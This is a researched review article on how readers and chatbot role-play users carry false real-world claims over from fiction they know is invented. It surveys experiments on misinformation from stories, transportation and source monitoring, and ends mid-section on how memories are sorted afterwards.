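# False Beliefs from AI Role-Play and Fiction That Users Know Is Invented

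## What counts as learning a false belief from fiction

People can pick up false beliefs about the world from stories, even when they know the stories are made up. Psychologists have studied this effect for decades, mostly with short printed stories. AI chatbots are a new setting for it, since many people now use them to write fiction and act out scenes with invented characters.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play the captain of a sailing ship, and the captain says he longs to cross "the Atlantic, the world's largest ocean". The user knows the captain is invented, but the Atlantic is real, and the largest ocean is actually the Pacific. If the captain's remark leads the user to answer "the Atlantic" in a quiz a week later, that is "carry-over", which means taking a false claim about the real world from known fiction into one's answers or beliefs. "Known fiction" means content that the reader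 or user understands to be invented while taking it in.

*Memory of Fictional Information* (Gander, Szita and colleagues, 2023) cites a study whose participants knew they were reading fiction but still came to believe afterwards that the Atlantic was the largest ocean.

### Two kinds of claim

The captain's sentence contains two claims. The first, that he longs to make the crossing, is a story-internal claim, which is true only within the story and which readers can check only against the text. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Prince Myshkin in Dostoevsky's novel *The Idiot*, who has epilepsy. A reader who denied this would have misunderstood the book. Likewise, a user who remembers what the captain longed for has remembered the story correctly. The second claim, that the Atlantic is the largest ocean, is about the real world.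 It is false whoever says it, and a user who comes away believing it has learned an error.

Fiction sometimes implies a claim about the real world without stating it. If the captain tells how his brother caught scurvy from a shipmate, the brother exists only in the story, but the episode implies that scurvy is contagious, when it actually comes from a lack of vitamin C. Gander and colleagues mention a reader who concludes from a novel that mental illness is contagious, and a viewer who concludes from cartoons that violence does little serious harm. Implied claims like these are harder for readers to notice and for experimenters to test than a plain misstatement about an ocean.

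### Carrying facts in and out

Readers can't treat everything in a story as untrue, because no story contains everything needed to understand it. To follow the captain's remark, the user has to supply the facts that oceans are wide, that ships cross them, and that crossings take time and can kill. Voinea and colleagues, following the philosopher Tamar Gendler, describe such facts as imported into the fiction from the actual world. Their example is that Dostoevsky's characters dress as nineteenth-century Russians did.

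People also learn facts about the real world from fiction. Someone who knew nothing about Russian dress before reading *The Idiot* knows something about it afterwards, and has learned it legitimately. Many people learned most of what they know about submarines or Tudor courts from novels and films. Relying on fiction this way is reasonable when the author probably knew the subject, the story is realistic, and the plot gave the author no reason to change the fact in question.

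The captain's remark passes all of these tests. An old sailor ought to know his oceans, the scene is realistic, and nothing in it requires the Atlantic to be bigger than it is. A reader could instead decide that the captain is a braggart who gets things wrong, or that the story takes place in a world with different geography. But readers normally want some hint before choosing either interpretation, and the scene offers none. So a person who exports the claim need not have been careless or confused. They formed the false belief about oceans through the same habit that gives readers true beliefs about Russian coats.

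Gander and colleagues define fictional information as information that comes from an act of imagination and that the person remembering it believes to be "decoupled" from the real world. Decoupled information is not meant to be judged true or false against reality. Fictional information does not have to involve a story, so the idea of a unicorn counts too.

They apply the definition piece by piece, which matters because a work of fiction can mix invention with fact. A novel can put an invented character in a real city under a real president. Someone who takes part in live fantasy role-play may remember assassinating a king, which was fiction, and hiding in a forest, which really happened. A label on a whole work doesn't separate the two. Voinea and colleagues report that Character.AI, a service where users chat with invented or borrowed characters, put a notice in the text box warning that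 "everything Characters say is made up". Read literally, that covers the captain's longing, his mistake about the Atlantic, and his correct statement that salt water is bad to drink, so the user still has to tell them apart.

Because the definition depends on what the person believes, a user can arrive at the same wrong quiz answer in two ways. The user may have taken the remark as background fact from the start, in which case they never decoupled it. Or they may have understood it as part of the make-believe and later forgotten that it was.

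### Remembering where a fact came from

That second route involves what psychologists call source monitoring, which is working out where a remembered piece of information came from. Suppose that a week after the role-play, the user gets the quiz question and thinks of "the Atlantic". Source monitoring is how they judge whether that answer came from a geography lesson, a documentary or the captain. Much of this is automatic, and some of it is deliberate reasoning ("I can't have learned that at school, because we had a map on the wall"). If the user remembers the answer but forgets that it came from the captain, they may mistake it for ordinary knowledge.

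Source monitoring is a natural but incomplete explanation for carry-over. Gander and colleagues point out that a single source often conveys both fact and fiction, as an educational children's book with talking animals does, so identifying the source is not enough to tell which items are fact. People also know that unicorns are fictional without remembering who told them. In the captain's case, a user could recall the whole scene vividly, remember exactly who made the remark, and still believe it, reasoning that sea captains know about oceans. That user would have remembered correctly but misjudged what to export from the fiction. Gander and colleagues propose further mechanisms that keep fact and fiction apart in memory, and hold that the separation usually succeeds.

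### Three other ways to be misled

Carry-over is easily confused with better-known problems, such as hallucination. If the user had opened a fresh chat, asked which ocean was the largest, and been told "the Atlantic", that would be an ordinary factual error of the sort people call a hallucination. The captain's words in the role-play are the same, but there the user asked the chatbot to play a character, while in the fresh chat the user asked for a fact and had reason to treat the reply as one. Some cases are mixed. A pupil who enjoys the captain's company may ask him real homework questions, and a wrong answer to a sincere question, even in a sailor's voice, is closer to a hallucination than to a line of dialogue.

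Deception is a different case. If somebody forges a news report that scientists have remeasured the oceans and found the Atlantic to be the largest, readers are misled because they think the report is real. Gander and colleagues exclude lies, false information and fake news from fictional information because these purport to be about the real world or aim to deceive. For carry-over, though, the audience's understanding matters more than the maker's motive. If a person reads and accepts a notice that a video is fabricated before watching it, the video is known fiction for that person, even if its maker meant to fool people. If that person later repeats a false claim from the video, this is the same kind of case as the captain example.

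Finally, a user might come to believe that the captain exists. Gander and colleagues mention Orson Welles's 1938 radio broadcast of *War of the Worlds*, which led listeners to believe that Martians were invading, and they treat regularly confusing fact and fiction as a sign of conditions such as schizophrenia and delusional disorder. Carry-over does not require this confusion, since the user in the example knows throughout that the captain is invented and is wrong only about the ocean.

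Voinea and colleagues argue that chatbot users in general are less confused about what is real than critics suppose. They draw on the philosopher Kendall Walton, who compared engaging with fiction to children's make-believe, in which a cup can serve as a doctor's stethoscope. A chatbot's text plays the same role as the cup. One woman who had set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend told a reporter, "I don't actually believe he's real", but insisted that his effects on her life were real. Another compared her chatbot relationship to reading romance novels. These remarks come from only a handful of people, and Voinea and colleagues also argue that companies design companion chatbots in ways that blur the line between fiction and reality. But the remarks show that a person can be deeply involved in a fiction and still correctly describe it as one, although recognizing the fiction doesn't protect them from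 believing a false claim within it.

### How people use AI for fiction

In role-play with a chatbot, the user usually sets up a character and a situation, then talks with the character and steers the plot. Creative use is broader and includes asking for finished stories, scripts or fan fiction. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young Character.AI users, describes people who write character briefs that combine world-building, a backstory and sample responses, then play scenes with dialogue in quotation marks and narration in italics. One user's plot had grown to three books. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), which draws on Reddit posts about the same service, describes users who replay plots they have read or watched, try out alternative endings, or put a troubled television character through therapy. One poster who loved the Victorian era was looking for a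 good chatbot to role-play it with. Historical role-play like this would contain many claims about the real world.

The share of chatbot use that involves fiction depends heavily on what one counts. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, classified 573,453 English-language conversations from a public collection of ChatGPT logs and found that 34% asked for fiction, including role-play. Two percent of the fiction users produced more than 80% of those conversations, and counting only one conversation per user lowers the share to 7.1%. The logs date from 2023 and 2024 and come from a free site that attracted technically minded users, so neither figure describes chatbot users in general. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT, as summarised in United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, put games and role-play at only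 0.4% of messages, with writing as a separate category.

Surveys of young people give much higher numbers, but many of them measure companionship, which may not involve fiction. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion in a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Some of them may only talk to a chatbot about their day, while a teenager who has a chatbot write stories may not consider it a companion. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) covers both uses in a representative survey of 1,060 American teenagers. Seventy-two percent had used an AI companion at least once, but only 12% said they used one for role-playing or imaginative scenarios.

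In a questionnaire, "role-play" can cover more than fiction. *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026) found that around a third of teenage chatbot users in the United States and Brazil often used chatbots for role-play, which can include rehearsing a real conversation with a parent or a crush. Its question about creative writing is a better guide to fiction. In the sample, 53% of the American teenagers had used AI for creative writing at some point, as had 70% of the Brazilians and 37% of the French. These surveys ask different people different questions, so they don't support even a rough total, but fiction with AI is clearly an ordinary activity for many teenagers, and a small group of users do it very heavily.

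### What researchers measure

These usage figures don't measure whether anyone came to believe something false. Researchers have to test people to find that out, and they do so in three main ways.

The most common evidence that someone has learned a false belief from fiction is their answer to a test question. In the standard experiment, people read stories containing planted errors and later take a general-knowledge quiz. The experimenter counts how often they answer with the planted error. In the captain example, the question would be "What is the largest ocean in the world?"

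Other researchers ask people to rate how true a statement seems, such as "The Atlantic is the largest ocean", usually on a numbered scale. These truth ratings detect smaller shifts in belief than a quiz does, but they are also affected by familiarity, since people tend to judge a statement truer if they have seen it before (the illusory truth effect).

The third target is broader attitudes, such as how dangerous someone thinks sea travel is or how much sympathy they have for sailors. These attitudes may not come from any single sentence in the story. Gander and colleagues give the example of a person who avoids dark places after watching a horror film. The fiction influences the person's behaviour, but no false statement is involved.

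These measures can give different results for the same person. The captain's user might write "the Atlantic" in a hurried quiz, then withdraw the answer after briefly picturing a globe. The same user might rate the false statement as slightly more plausible than before and still answer "the Pacific" when asked directly. Someone else might get every ocean right but leave the role-play with a much rosier view of life at sea. An experiment that finds an effect on one measure has therefore not shown an effect on the others, and a wrong quiz answer is weaker evidence of a settled belief than it looks.

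## The case that readers take errors from stories they know are invented

These wrong quiz answers may be weak evidence, but they turn up very reliably after people read fiction, and several psychologists have concluded that knowing a story is invented gives little protection against its errors. Those most closely associated with this view are Elizabeth Marsh, Lisa Fazio, Richard Gerrig, Deborah Prentice, Melanie Green and David Rapp. They differ on details, but their combined argument is roughly as follows.

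Readers tend to accept a sentence as they understand it, and rejecting it afterwards takes effort. A good story gives them little reason to make that effort and leaves them little attention for it. They then store the story's false claim in memory with everything else they know, and it comes to mind when someone asks about the subject. Knowing that the characters are invented doesn't interrupt this process, because no step depends on whether they exist.

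### The standard experiment

Most later work copies or adapts the procedure from *Learning Facts From Fiction* (Marsh, Meade and Roediger, 2003). Participants read several short stories whose characters mention facts about the real world in passing. The experimenters write each of these sentences in three versions. In the accurate version, a character wants to cross the Pacific, the world's largest ocean. In the misleading version, he wants to cross the Atlantic, which he wrongly calls the world's largest ocean. In the neutral version, he wants to cross the world's largest ocean, which the story never names. Each participant gets a mixture of versions, and the experimenters rotate them between participants so that an especially easy or hard fact can't distort the comparison.

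After reading, participants do an unrelated task so that the stories are no longer fresh in their minds. In the original study this was a visual-spatial task, according to Houts (2021), whose master's thesis *Facts from Fiction* reused the stories. Participants then take the general-knowledge quiz, which has open questions, some about facts from the stories and others filler. They are told not to guess and to leave a question blank if they don't know the answer.

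Researchers call it a misinformation answer when someone repeats the specific error planted in the story. Here, "Atlantic" would be a misinformation answer, while "Indian" would be an ordinary mistake. Some people already think the Atlantic is the largest ocean, and researchers use the neutral version to estimate how common that is. They measure carry-over by how much more often people write "Atlantic" after the misleading version than after the neutral one.

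In three experiments, Marsh and colleagues found that reading a claim in a story made people more likely to give it as an answer, whether it was right or wrong. This held for both obscure and better-known facts, and reading the stories repeatedly made the effect larger.

A later experiment with 72 undergraduates, which reused 24 of the 2003 facts, gives an idea of the size:

| Version in the story | Planted error given | Correct answer given |
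|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.5% | 51.4% |
| Neutral | 4.6% | 30.6% |
| Misleading | 36.5% | 21.2% |

The misleading version raised the rate of planted errors by about 32 percentage points over the neutral one, a large effect for a single sentence in a short story. Correct answers fell by only about 9 points, so most of the extra errors replaced blanks and other mistakes. The typical misled reader didn't know the right answer to begin with and picked up a wrong one. Participants left about 42% of the story questions blank, which suggests that they took seriously the instruction not to guess.

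In the same experiment, each participant read one story with a dependable narrator and one whose narrator admitted to a poor memory. Participants repeated 40.6% of the dependable narrator's errors and 32.3% of the forgetful one's. The narrator's reliability made some difference, but participants still repeated nearly a third of the errors from a narrator who had given them reason to doubt him.

Houts split the original stories into shorter ones and again found that planted errors lowered accuracy on the quiz.

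Marsh and Fazio told some participants before they read the stories that these were fictional and that authors often take liberties with facts, according to *Fictional Persuasion, Transparency, and the Aim of Belief* (Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti, 2017). In one story, a character pointed to a compass and called it the main tool for navigating by the stars (the right answer is a sextant). Marsh and Fazio reported in *Learning errors from fiction* (2006) that the warning did not reduce reliance on the stories. In *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013), Fazio and colleagues found that participants picked up errors from stories even on questions they had earlier answered correctly with the highest confidence.

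### "I knew that already"

Marsh and colleagues also asked participants where their answers came from. Participants were aware of using the stories, but reading a fact in a story also made them more likely to believe they had known it before the experiment. This happened even with planted errors that people rarely produced unless they had read them in a story.

If someone reads that the Pacific is the largest ocean and then says they already knew it, they are probably right. But if hardly anyone gives a particular wrong answer without reading the story, most of the readers who say they already knew it must have learned it from the story and misremembered it as something they knew before.

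In the captain example, this would be a user who says, "Yes, the captain mentioned it, but I knew that anyway." Remembering who said it doesn't help this user, who thinks the captain confirmed a fact they had already learned from a reliable source. If they thought they knew it only from a story, they would have a reason to look it up.

Some of this may be hindsight, since people often overestimate what they knew before they were told, whatever the source. The result therefore doesn't show that fiction is special in this respect. But it does mean that when readers can name the story a claim came from, that is poor evidence that they don't believe the claim.

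### Earlier studies of belief

Before anyone ran the quiz experiment, Gerrig and Prentice looked for carry-over in how quickly people judge statements. In *The Representation of Fictional Information* (1991), they gave readers stories containing assertions about the real world. One story from this research, about 20 pages long, follows a college student whose friends kidnap him as a birthday prank. Each assertion had a true version and a false one, such as "mental illness is contagious". After the reading, the experimenters timed participants as they judged whether statements were true in the real world. Participants took longer to judge a statement if the story had contained the false version.

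A delay is a subtle effect, since someone can hesitate over whether mental illness is contagious and still correctly say that it isn't. But it indicates that the story's version had entered the memory people use to judge real-world facts and was interfering with their judgments. If readers kept fiction completely separate from their knowledge of the world, the story should not have slowed them down.

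In their second experiment, Gerrig and Prentice found that fictional information also shows some features of separate storage. They proposed that readers form "hybrid representations", partly merged with real-world knowledge and partly separate from it. People who cite the study as proof that the brain can't tell fact from fiction omit this finding.

Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis (1997) used ratings of agreement instead of reaction times. Students read stories whose characters made weak, unsupported assertions, some of them blatantly false, such as that aerobic exercise weakens the heart and lungs. Readers became more inclined to accept the assertions, but only when the story was set at a university other than their own. A natural explanation is that people read more critically when they know the setting. A Princeton student reading a story set at Princeton is already checking its details against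 what they know, and may check the medical claims too.

That explanation has not held up well. Wheeler, Green and Brock ran three exact replications in *Fictional narratives change beliefs* (1999). Each time, they reproduced the main result, that readers became more accepting of what the characters said, but not the difference between home and away settings. To find out why, they measured how closely participants had scrutinized the stories and how much participants enjoyed effortful thinking in general.

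The replications mostly support the view in this section, since the effect held up better than its supposed limit. They also overturned one of the more hopeful findings in this area, that a familiar setting is enough to put readers on their guard.

### Testing the label itself

All of these participants read fiction, so the studies can't show how much difference the fiction label makes. To find that out, researchers have to give people the same text and tell some of them it is true.

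Strange and Leung (1999), in *How Anecdotal Accounts in News and in Fiction Can Influence Judgments of a Social Problem's Urgency, Causes, and Cures*, studied 95 participants. Some read no story. The others read about a teenager planning to drop out of high school, presented as either news or fiction. One account focused on problems at his inner-city school, and the other on his own emotional and motivational problems. Both the news and the fiction influenced what readers thought about the causes of dropping out across the United States, and about the solutions. The fiction's influence would be surprising if readers treated it as make-believe, because an invented boy is no evidence about a whole country, and even a true story about one boy would be thin evidence.

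Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, ran the most thorough tests of whether labelling a story as invented changes its effect on readers' beliefs. In their first three experiments, with 97, 69 and 274 students, participants read "Murder at the Mall", in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. Some participants believed it was a newspaper report. Others read a bold notice saying that it came from a fiction magazine and that any resemblance to real people was coincidental. In the third experiment, some learned that the events were a doctor's dream. Participants then answered questions about how common such stabbings are, whether psychiatric patients should be free to go out unsupervised, and whether the world is just. Whether the story was presented as news, fiction or a dream made no reliable difference to their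 answers.

An obvious problem with this result is that many participants forgot the label or never took it in, so it couldn't have helped them much. In the first experiment, 32 of the 97 got the label wrong or said they didn't know. In the third, which repeated the label on every page, 91 people got it wrong.

In the fourth experiment, Green and Brock made the label hard to miss. Before reading, each participant marked whether the coming story was fiction or nonfiction, then saw the correct answer. Only one of the 84 people in the fiction group got the label wrong afterwards. The story was about a starving boy and his dog, stranded on an ice floe, who refuse to harm each other. Participants who read it agreed more with statements about loyalty and friendship than people who had not, and again it made no difference whether they thought it was fiction or nonfiction.

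This is the best evidence in the group because the readers plainly knew what they were reading, but the change in belief was modest. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement was 4.75 among readers of the story and 4.50 among everyone else. The earlier experiments also had a few exceptions. In the second, among people who remembered the label, those who thought the murder was real moved further toward the story's view on two of the four measures. In the first, one measure went the other way. A modest effect of the label could easily go unnoticed in samples this small.

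A much larger study also found no difference, though on different measures. *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact* (Hartung, Withers and colleagues, 2017) reports an online experiment in which 1,742 people, most of them Dutch speakers, read short literary stories introduced as either fictional or based on true events. The label had no detectable effect on how people read, how immersed they felt or how well they remembered the events. Some earlier studies had found that people read texts faster and remembered the situations better when the texts were presented as newspaper articles rather than novels. Hartung and colleagues suggest that those readers were responding to what they expected from a newspaper, such as its style and the reasons people read one, rather than to whether the events had happened.

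They did not test whether readers formed new beliefs, so their result bears on carry-over only indirectly. If the word "fictional" made readers more skeptical, it might also have changed their reading speed or absorption, but they found no difference in either. Readers could still enjoy two stories in the same way and trust one more as a source of facts.

The label studies are also limited because their belief questions mostly concerned attitudes and general impressions, such as whether malls are dangerous. Readers might pay less attention to the label on those questions than on factual ones, such as which ocean is largest. The quiz experiments do test factual knowledge, but most of them don't include a group that reads the same story as fact.

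### Acceptance by default

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why labeling a story as fiction does so little to stop readers from believing its errors. One draws on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who argued that people believe whatever they read or hear as they take it in, and can reject it only afterwards. The common-sense alternative is that people first understand a claim and then decide whether to accept it. If Gilbert is right, anything that interrupts the process should leave people believing too much, because it stops them from rejecting what they have already accepted.

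Gilbert, Krull and Malone tested this in 1990 by showing participants made-up definitions of supposed foreign words, each then labelled true or false. On some trials a tone interrupted them, and they had to respond to it. Interruption made people more likely to remember false definitions as true, but not to remember true ones as false. If it had only muddled their memories, both errors should have become more common.

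In 1993, Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone had participants read crime reports in which the color of the text showed which statements were false, then recommend a prison sentence. Participants who had to do a second task while reading were more swayed by the false statements, and recommended longer sentences when the false details made the crime sound worse.

If the theory applies to fiction, readers first believe what the captain says about the Atlantic and would have to go back to undo that belief. The fit is imperfect because Gilbert's participants learned that particular sentences were false, whereas a reader who has only a fiction label must find the error as well as reject it. Other psychologists dispute that acceptance is automatic, and their replies are an important part of the opposing case.

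In *Psychological Processes Underlying Literary Impact*, Gerrig and Rapp (2004) propose a general account of reading in which readers have to work to reject what they take from a story, and do so only if they are motivated. They call this a "willing construction of disbelief." The phrase revises the "willing suspension of disbelief" that people often use to describe enjoying fiction, which implies that readers start out skeptical and agree to stop.

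### Absorption in the story

A reader caught up in a story is unlikely to have that motivation. Green and Brock call this state transportation, an absorption in which attention, feeling and mental imagery all center on the story's events. They measured it with a questionnaire, asking readers, for example, whether they could picture the events and whether their minds had wandered.

They suggest being transported into a story changes beliefs in several ways. Transported readers may temporarily lose touch with facts that contradict the story, and they argue with it less. The events can feel something like personal experience, which is a powerful source of attitudes. Readers also grow fond of the characters and may adopt their opinions. *Imagine This* (2026), listed on Duke University's page for Elizabeth Marsh, starts from a related finding that memories of scenes in films and novels resemble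 memories of lived experience in many ways.

Green and Brock tested whether absorbed readers were less critical by asking participants in the second experiment to go back through the murder story and circle any "false notes", meaning parts that contradicted a fact or made no sense, a task they called Pinocchio circling. Highly transported readers circled about 4 passages on average, and the others circled about 10.5. Across the first three experiments combined, the more transported readers also held beliefs closer to those the story implied.

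These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way. A person who already thinks malls are dangerous might find the murder story more gripping. Green and Brock checked this with 50 students whose beliefs they had measured five to nine weeks earlier, and found that those beliefs did not predict who became transported. Noticing a lot of false notes might also make a reader less absorbed.

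The fourth experiment tested causation more directly by disrupting readers' absorption in the story. Some participants had to look for words too difficult for a fourth-grade reader (a child of nine or ten) while they read about the boy and the dog. They reported less transportation than people who read normally, and their agreement with the story's values averaged 4.65, against 4.86. The difference was in the predicted direction but small, and it was not statistically significant once the analysis controlled for how well participants recognized details of the story.

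How transported readers use their existing knowledge may matter as much as how much of it they use. The psychologists Appel and Maleckar point out that a story tends to remind people of experiences that agree with it. Strange and Leung found that these memories helped readers generalize from the teenager in the story to the whole country. A reader who once knew a boy like that may feel they are drawing on their own evidence, even though the story determined which evidence came to mind.

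Transportation less clearly explains errors like the one about the Atlantic. The murder story is gripping and changed beliefs close to its subject, whereas a planted error about an ocean is a passing detail. In *Learning misinformation from fictional sources*, Fazio, Marsh and Dolan (2014) ask whether stories are an especially potent source of such errors, and describe two effects that may oppose each other. Transportation may make readers less likely to notice an error, but stories also encourage people to connect events, which may leave less attention for individual facts. A user anxious to know whether the captain survives the storm might not take in what he said about oceans.

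### Memory without the source

Another explanation is that source monitoring fails after reading, because readers remember the claim while their memory that it came from the story fades. People tend to answer quiz questions with whatever comes to mind most easily, and these readers have recently seen "Atlantic" next to "largest ocean".

This would explain why people feel they knew a planted error all along, since an answer that comes to mind easily feels like something they have long known. The effect should also be stronger after a delay, when readers remember the claim better than the story, and some studies have found stronger effects after two weeks.

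Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, since participants in the 2003 experiments knew that they were using the stories. Marsh, Balota and Roediger (2005), in a study of aging also titled *Learning facts from fiction*, gave the stories to younger adults, healthy older adults and people with very mild or mild Alzheimer's disease. Healthy older adults showed a smaller misinformation effect than younger ones, and the stories had less influence on people with dementia. If the errors came mainly from losing track of sources, people with poorer memories should have made more of them. The researchers concluded that learning errors from a story depends on episodic memory, which is memory for particular events. A reader has to remember the captain's remark fairly well to repeat it.

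That result makes carry-over look less like a failure of memory. The people most likely to carry over an error may be those who absorb and remember the story and have no particular reason to doubt the sentence containing the error.

### Why the habit usually pays

Marsh, Cantor and Brashier (2016), in *Believing that Humans Swallow Spiders in Their Sleep*, argue that people pick up false beliefs through the same processes that give them true ones, not because they are gullible. People assume that what they hear is true, which is sensible because most of it is. They treat statements that are easy to process as more likely to be true, which is also usually right. They draw inferences from what they know and build new learning on old. Because checking every statement against memory in detail would be exhausting, they accept anything that seems close enough to what they remember.

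Stories engage all of these habits. Butler, Dennis and Marsh (2012), in *Inferring facts from fiction*, found that correct and incorrect information in a story also affected readers' memory for related information that the text did not directly state. Someone who reads that the Atlantic is the largest ocean might infer that the Pacific is smaller. Readers' willingness to accept a near match explains why the captain's mistake is so effective. The Atlantic is a very large ocean, so the sentence sounds about right. If he had said the Red Sea, far more readers would have noticed the error. Consistent with this, Houts found that people were more likely to repeat subtle errors, such as calling Saturn the biggest planet, than absurd ones, such as calling Pluto the biggest.

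The same experiments that show the harm also show benefits. In the study of 72 undergraduates, the accurate version of a sentence raised correct answers from 30.6% to 51.4%. A reader who refused to learn anything from fiction would have avoided the planted errors but missed that 21-point gain. *Using Fictional Sources in the Classroom* (Marsh, Butler and Umanath, 2012) notes that teachers already use fiction to teach course content. Both laboratory and classroom studies show that students learn accurate facts from it, along with the author's errors.

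Whether readers benefit from trusting the facts in stories depends on how often the author is right. The standard experiment plants as many false facts as true ones, which makes this habit look worse than it is. In a carefully researched historical novel, true background facts probably far outnumber false ones, so a reader who believes them all learns much more that is true than false. The same reader would do much worse with a fluent, plausible author who didn't check the facts.

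## The case that people mostly keep fiction and fact apart

Other psychologists accept that false details can carry over from fiction into belief, but they note that the standard experiment uses the kind of error readers are most likely to miss: a minor, plausible detail in a realistic story, from a character nobody has reason to doubt. They argue that under other conditions people usually discount what they read in fiction.

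Gander and colleagues regard keeping fiction and fact apart as a basic human ability. Children start pretend play at around 12 months, and a person who regularly based plans on fictional events would get into trouble.

### Checking claims while reading

Gilbert's experiments challenge this view, because they suggested that people believe what they read at first and can reject it only with effort. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don’t have to believe everything you read*, argue that Gilbert had tested a special case, because his participants read about invented things, such as an imaginary animal called a "glark", and had no knowledge to check the statements against.

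Richter and colleagues propose that readers normally check claims as part of understanding them. To picture the situation a sentence describes, readers have to draw on what they know about such situations, so they often notice when the sentence contradicts that knowledge. Checking takes little effort because the relevant knowledge comes to mind anyway. If the theory is right, readers who know enough about the subject can reject a false statement quickly, even while distracted.

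In the first experiment, 36 psychology students read 96 statements, each followed by the word "true" or "false". On half of the trials, a tone sounded while that word was on the screen, and the students had to press a key. Half of the statements were about things people are sure of, such as whether soft soap is edible, and the rest were about things people are unsure of, such as whether toothpaste contains sulfur. The students later had a few seconds to say whether each statement was true.

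The distraction lowered correct answers for false statements on unfamiliar matters from 55% to 45%, much as Gilbert would have predicted. When the false statements were on familiar matters, correct answers fell only from 83% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

The second experiment, with 38 students, used only statements about familiar matters and left out the words "true" and "false". Some students had to remember whether each statement was true, while others only had to memorize the statements. Both groups later judged the statements equally well, and the distraction made no difference. This suggests that people check familiar claims even when nobody asks them to.

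In the third experiment, 32 students saw three-word statements one word at a time and judged whether a word was spelled correctly. The statement's truth didn't matter for this task. But when the last word was spelled correctly, students took about 893 milliseconds to say so if it completed a false statement, and 744 if it completed a true one. They seem to have started rejecting the false statements automatically, which slowed their "yes" answers about the spelling.

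These experiments are a good reply to the claim that people believe everything at first, but they are less reassuring about stories. The familiar false statements were blatant, and nearly everyone in a preliminary test had confidently rejected them. For many readers, the captain's remark is more like the statement about toothpaste, because they have some idea which ocean is largest but aren't sure. When people were unsure, Richter and colleagues found the same weakness as Gilbert, so the two theories make similar predictions about which readers are most likely to pick up a planted error.

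The participants also read isolated sentences rather than stories. Other evidence suggests that readers do some checking in stories too. Richter and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Murray Singer, who found that people slowed down at sentences in everyday stories when the context and their own knowledge made them false. But Wertgen and Richter (2020), who also study this checking, acknowledge that readers reuse false information in later tests even when they know in principle that it is false.

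Both camps agree that plausibility matters. Marsh did much of the work showing how readily people learn errors from fiction, but Marsh and Yang (2017), in *Believing Things That Are Not True*, accept that readers tolerate fewer errors as the errors become more blatant.

### Large claims and passing details

If readers check claims against what they already think, a story should be unlikely to change their minds about a major, contentious issue. Nera, Pantazi and Klein (2018) tested this in *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, using an episode of *The X-Files*. In the episode, the two main characters uncover a global elite's plot to take over the United States using alien technology.

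In the first study, 78 participants in Belgium watched the full 44-minute episode. Thirty-seven of them rated their agreement with three statements about conspiracies after watching, and the other 41 did so before. One statement was that Western governments will carry out assassinations to protect some secrets. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who had seen the episode averaged 4.35, and people who had not yet seen it averaged 4.83. The researchers had expected agreement to be higher after the episode, but it was lower, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

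Nera and colleagues then ran a larger study with 166 people in the UK, who read a summary of the episode and watched its last eight minutes. This time they found no difference in either direction. When they combined the two studies, the data favored no effect over an increase in conspiracy beliefs by about 20 to 1.

This is the clearest failure of fiction to persuade in this literature. Nera and colleagues contrast it with Oliver Stone's film *JFK*, which Lisa Butler and others found had influenced viewers' beliefs about President Kennedy's assassination. Stone presented his film as the product of serious journalistic research, and it contained nothing supernatural, whereas the *X-Files* viewers gave low ratings to the idea that the alien part of the plot was based on fact. Nera and colleagues also suggest that the episode gave skeptical viewers few good arguments, and that people already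 look down on conspiracy theories.

Viewers more inclined to believe in conspiracies enjoyed the episode more, apparently because they found it more plausible and coherent. This fits the idea that people judge a story by what they already believe.

*Leave the world(view) behind, but keep the words* (Miani, Adornetti and colleagues, 2026) offers a little further support. The researchers showed Italian students the apocalyptic thriller *Leave the World Behind* to study how the students wrote about it. Some filled in a questionnaire about conspiracies before the film and others afterwards, and the two groups' scores did not differ in the first study (161 students against 124) or the second (48 against 52). But this comparison was only a check on whether task order mattered, and the researchers had deliberately chosen a film that isn't overtly about a conspiracy.

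Both sets of results concern beliefs about how the world is run. People form these over many years, and one evening's viewing is unlikely to change them much. Nobody asked the *X-Files* viewers about small facts. The episode refers to real things such as the Patriot Act, an American surveillance law. A viewer could have dismissed the alien plot and still believed a wrong date for the law if a character had given one. The null result is therefore weak evidence about errors like the captain's. It also doesn't show that fiction generally fails to change attitudes, since the stories about the mall murder and the high-school student did change readers' opinions.

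A reader following the plot may also not take in small facts. In *Learning misinformation from fictional sources*, Fazio and colleagues compared errors in a coherent story with errors in a list of sentences, matching the two kinds of text in several ways. In both experiments, people picked up more errors from the list, even though they found the story more engaging.

The researchers also had some participants fill in missing letters as they read, which made them focus on individual words and sentences. This increased carry-over from the story but not from the list, presumably because people already process each sentence in a list separately. Fazio and colleagues concluded that how people process a text matters more than how engaged they are.

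That counts against the idea that absorption makes fiction an especially strong source of factual errors. But it isn't good evidence that readers keep fact and fiction apart, because the story's readers seem to have failed to take in some of the errors rather than recognized them as fiction. When the letter task made them read more closely, they learned more of the errors.

### Sorting memories afterwards

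A reader who absorbs an error can still catch it when recalling it later. Gander and colleagues propose three mechanisms people then use to tell remembered fiction from remembered fact.

One way people keep fiction and fact apart is by reasoning from content. Someone who remembers a flying broom can work out that it must be fictional because brooms don't fly, even if they don't remember where the idea came from. This reasoning is slow and deliberate, so it should work less well when the person is distracted while trying to remember. It can't help with realistic fiction, whose content fits the real world.

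Source monitoring also helps people keep fiction and fact apart. People who trace a memory to a novel, for instance by recalling the armchair where they read it, can infer that the information is fictional. This fails when they remember the wrong source, or when they have met the information so often that they no longer connect it with a particular source.

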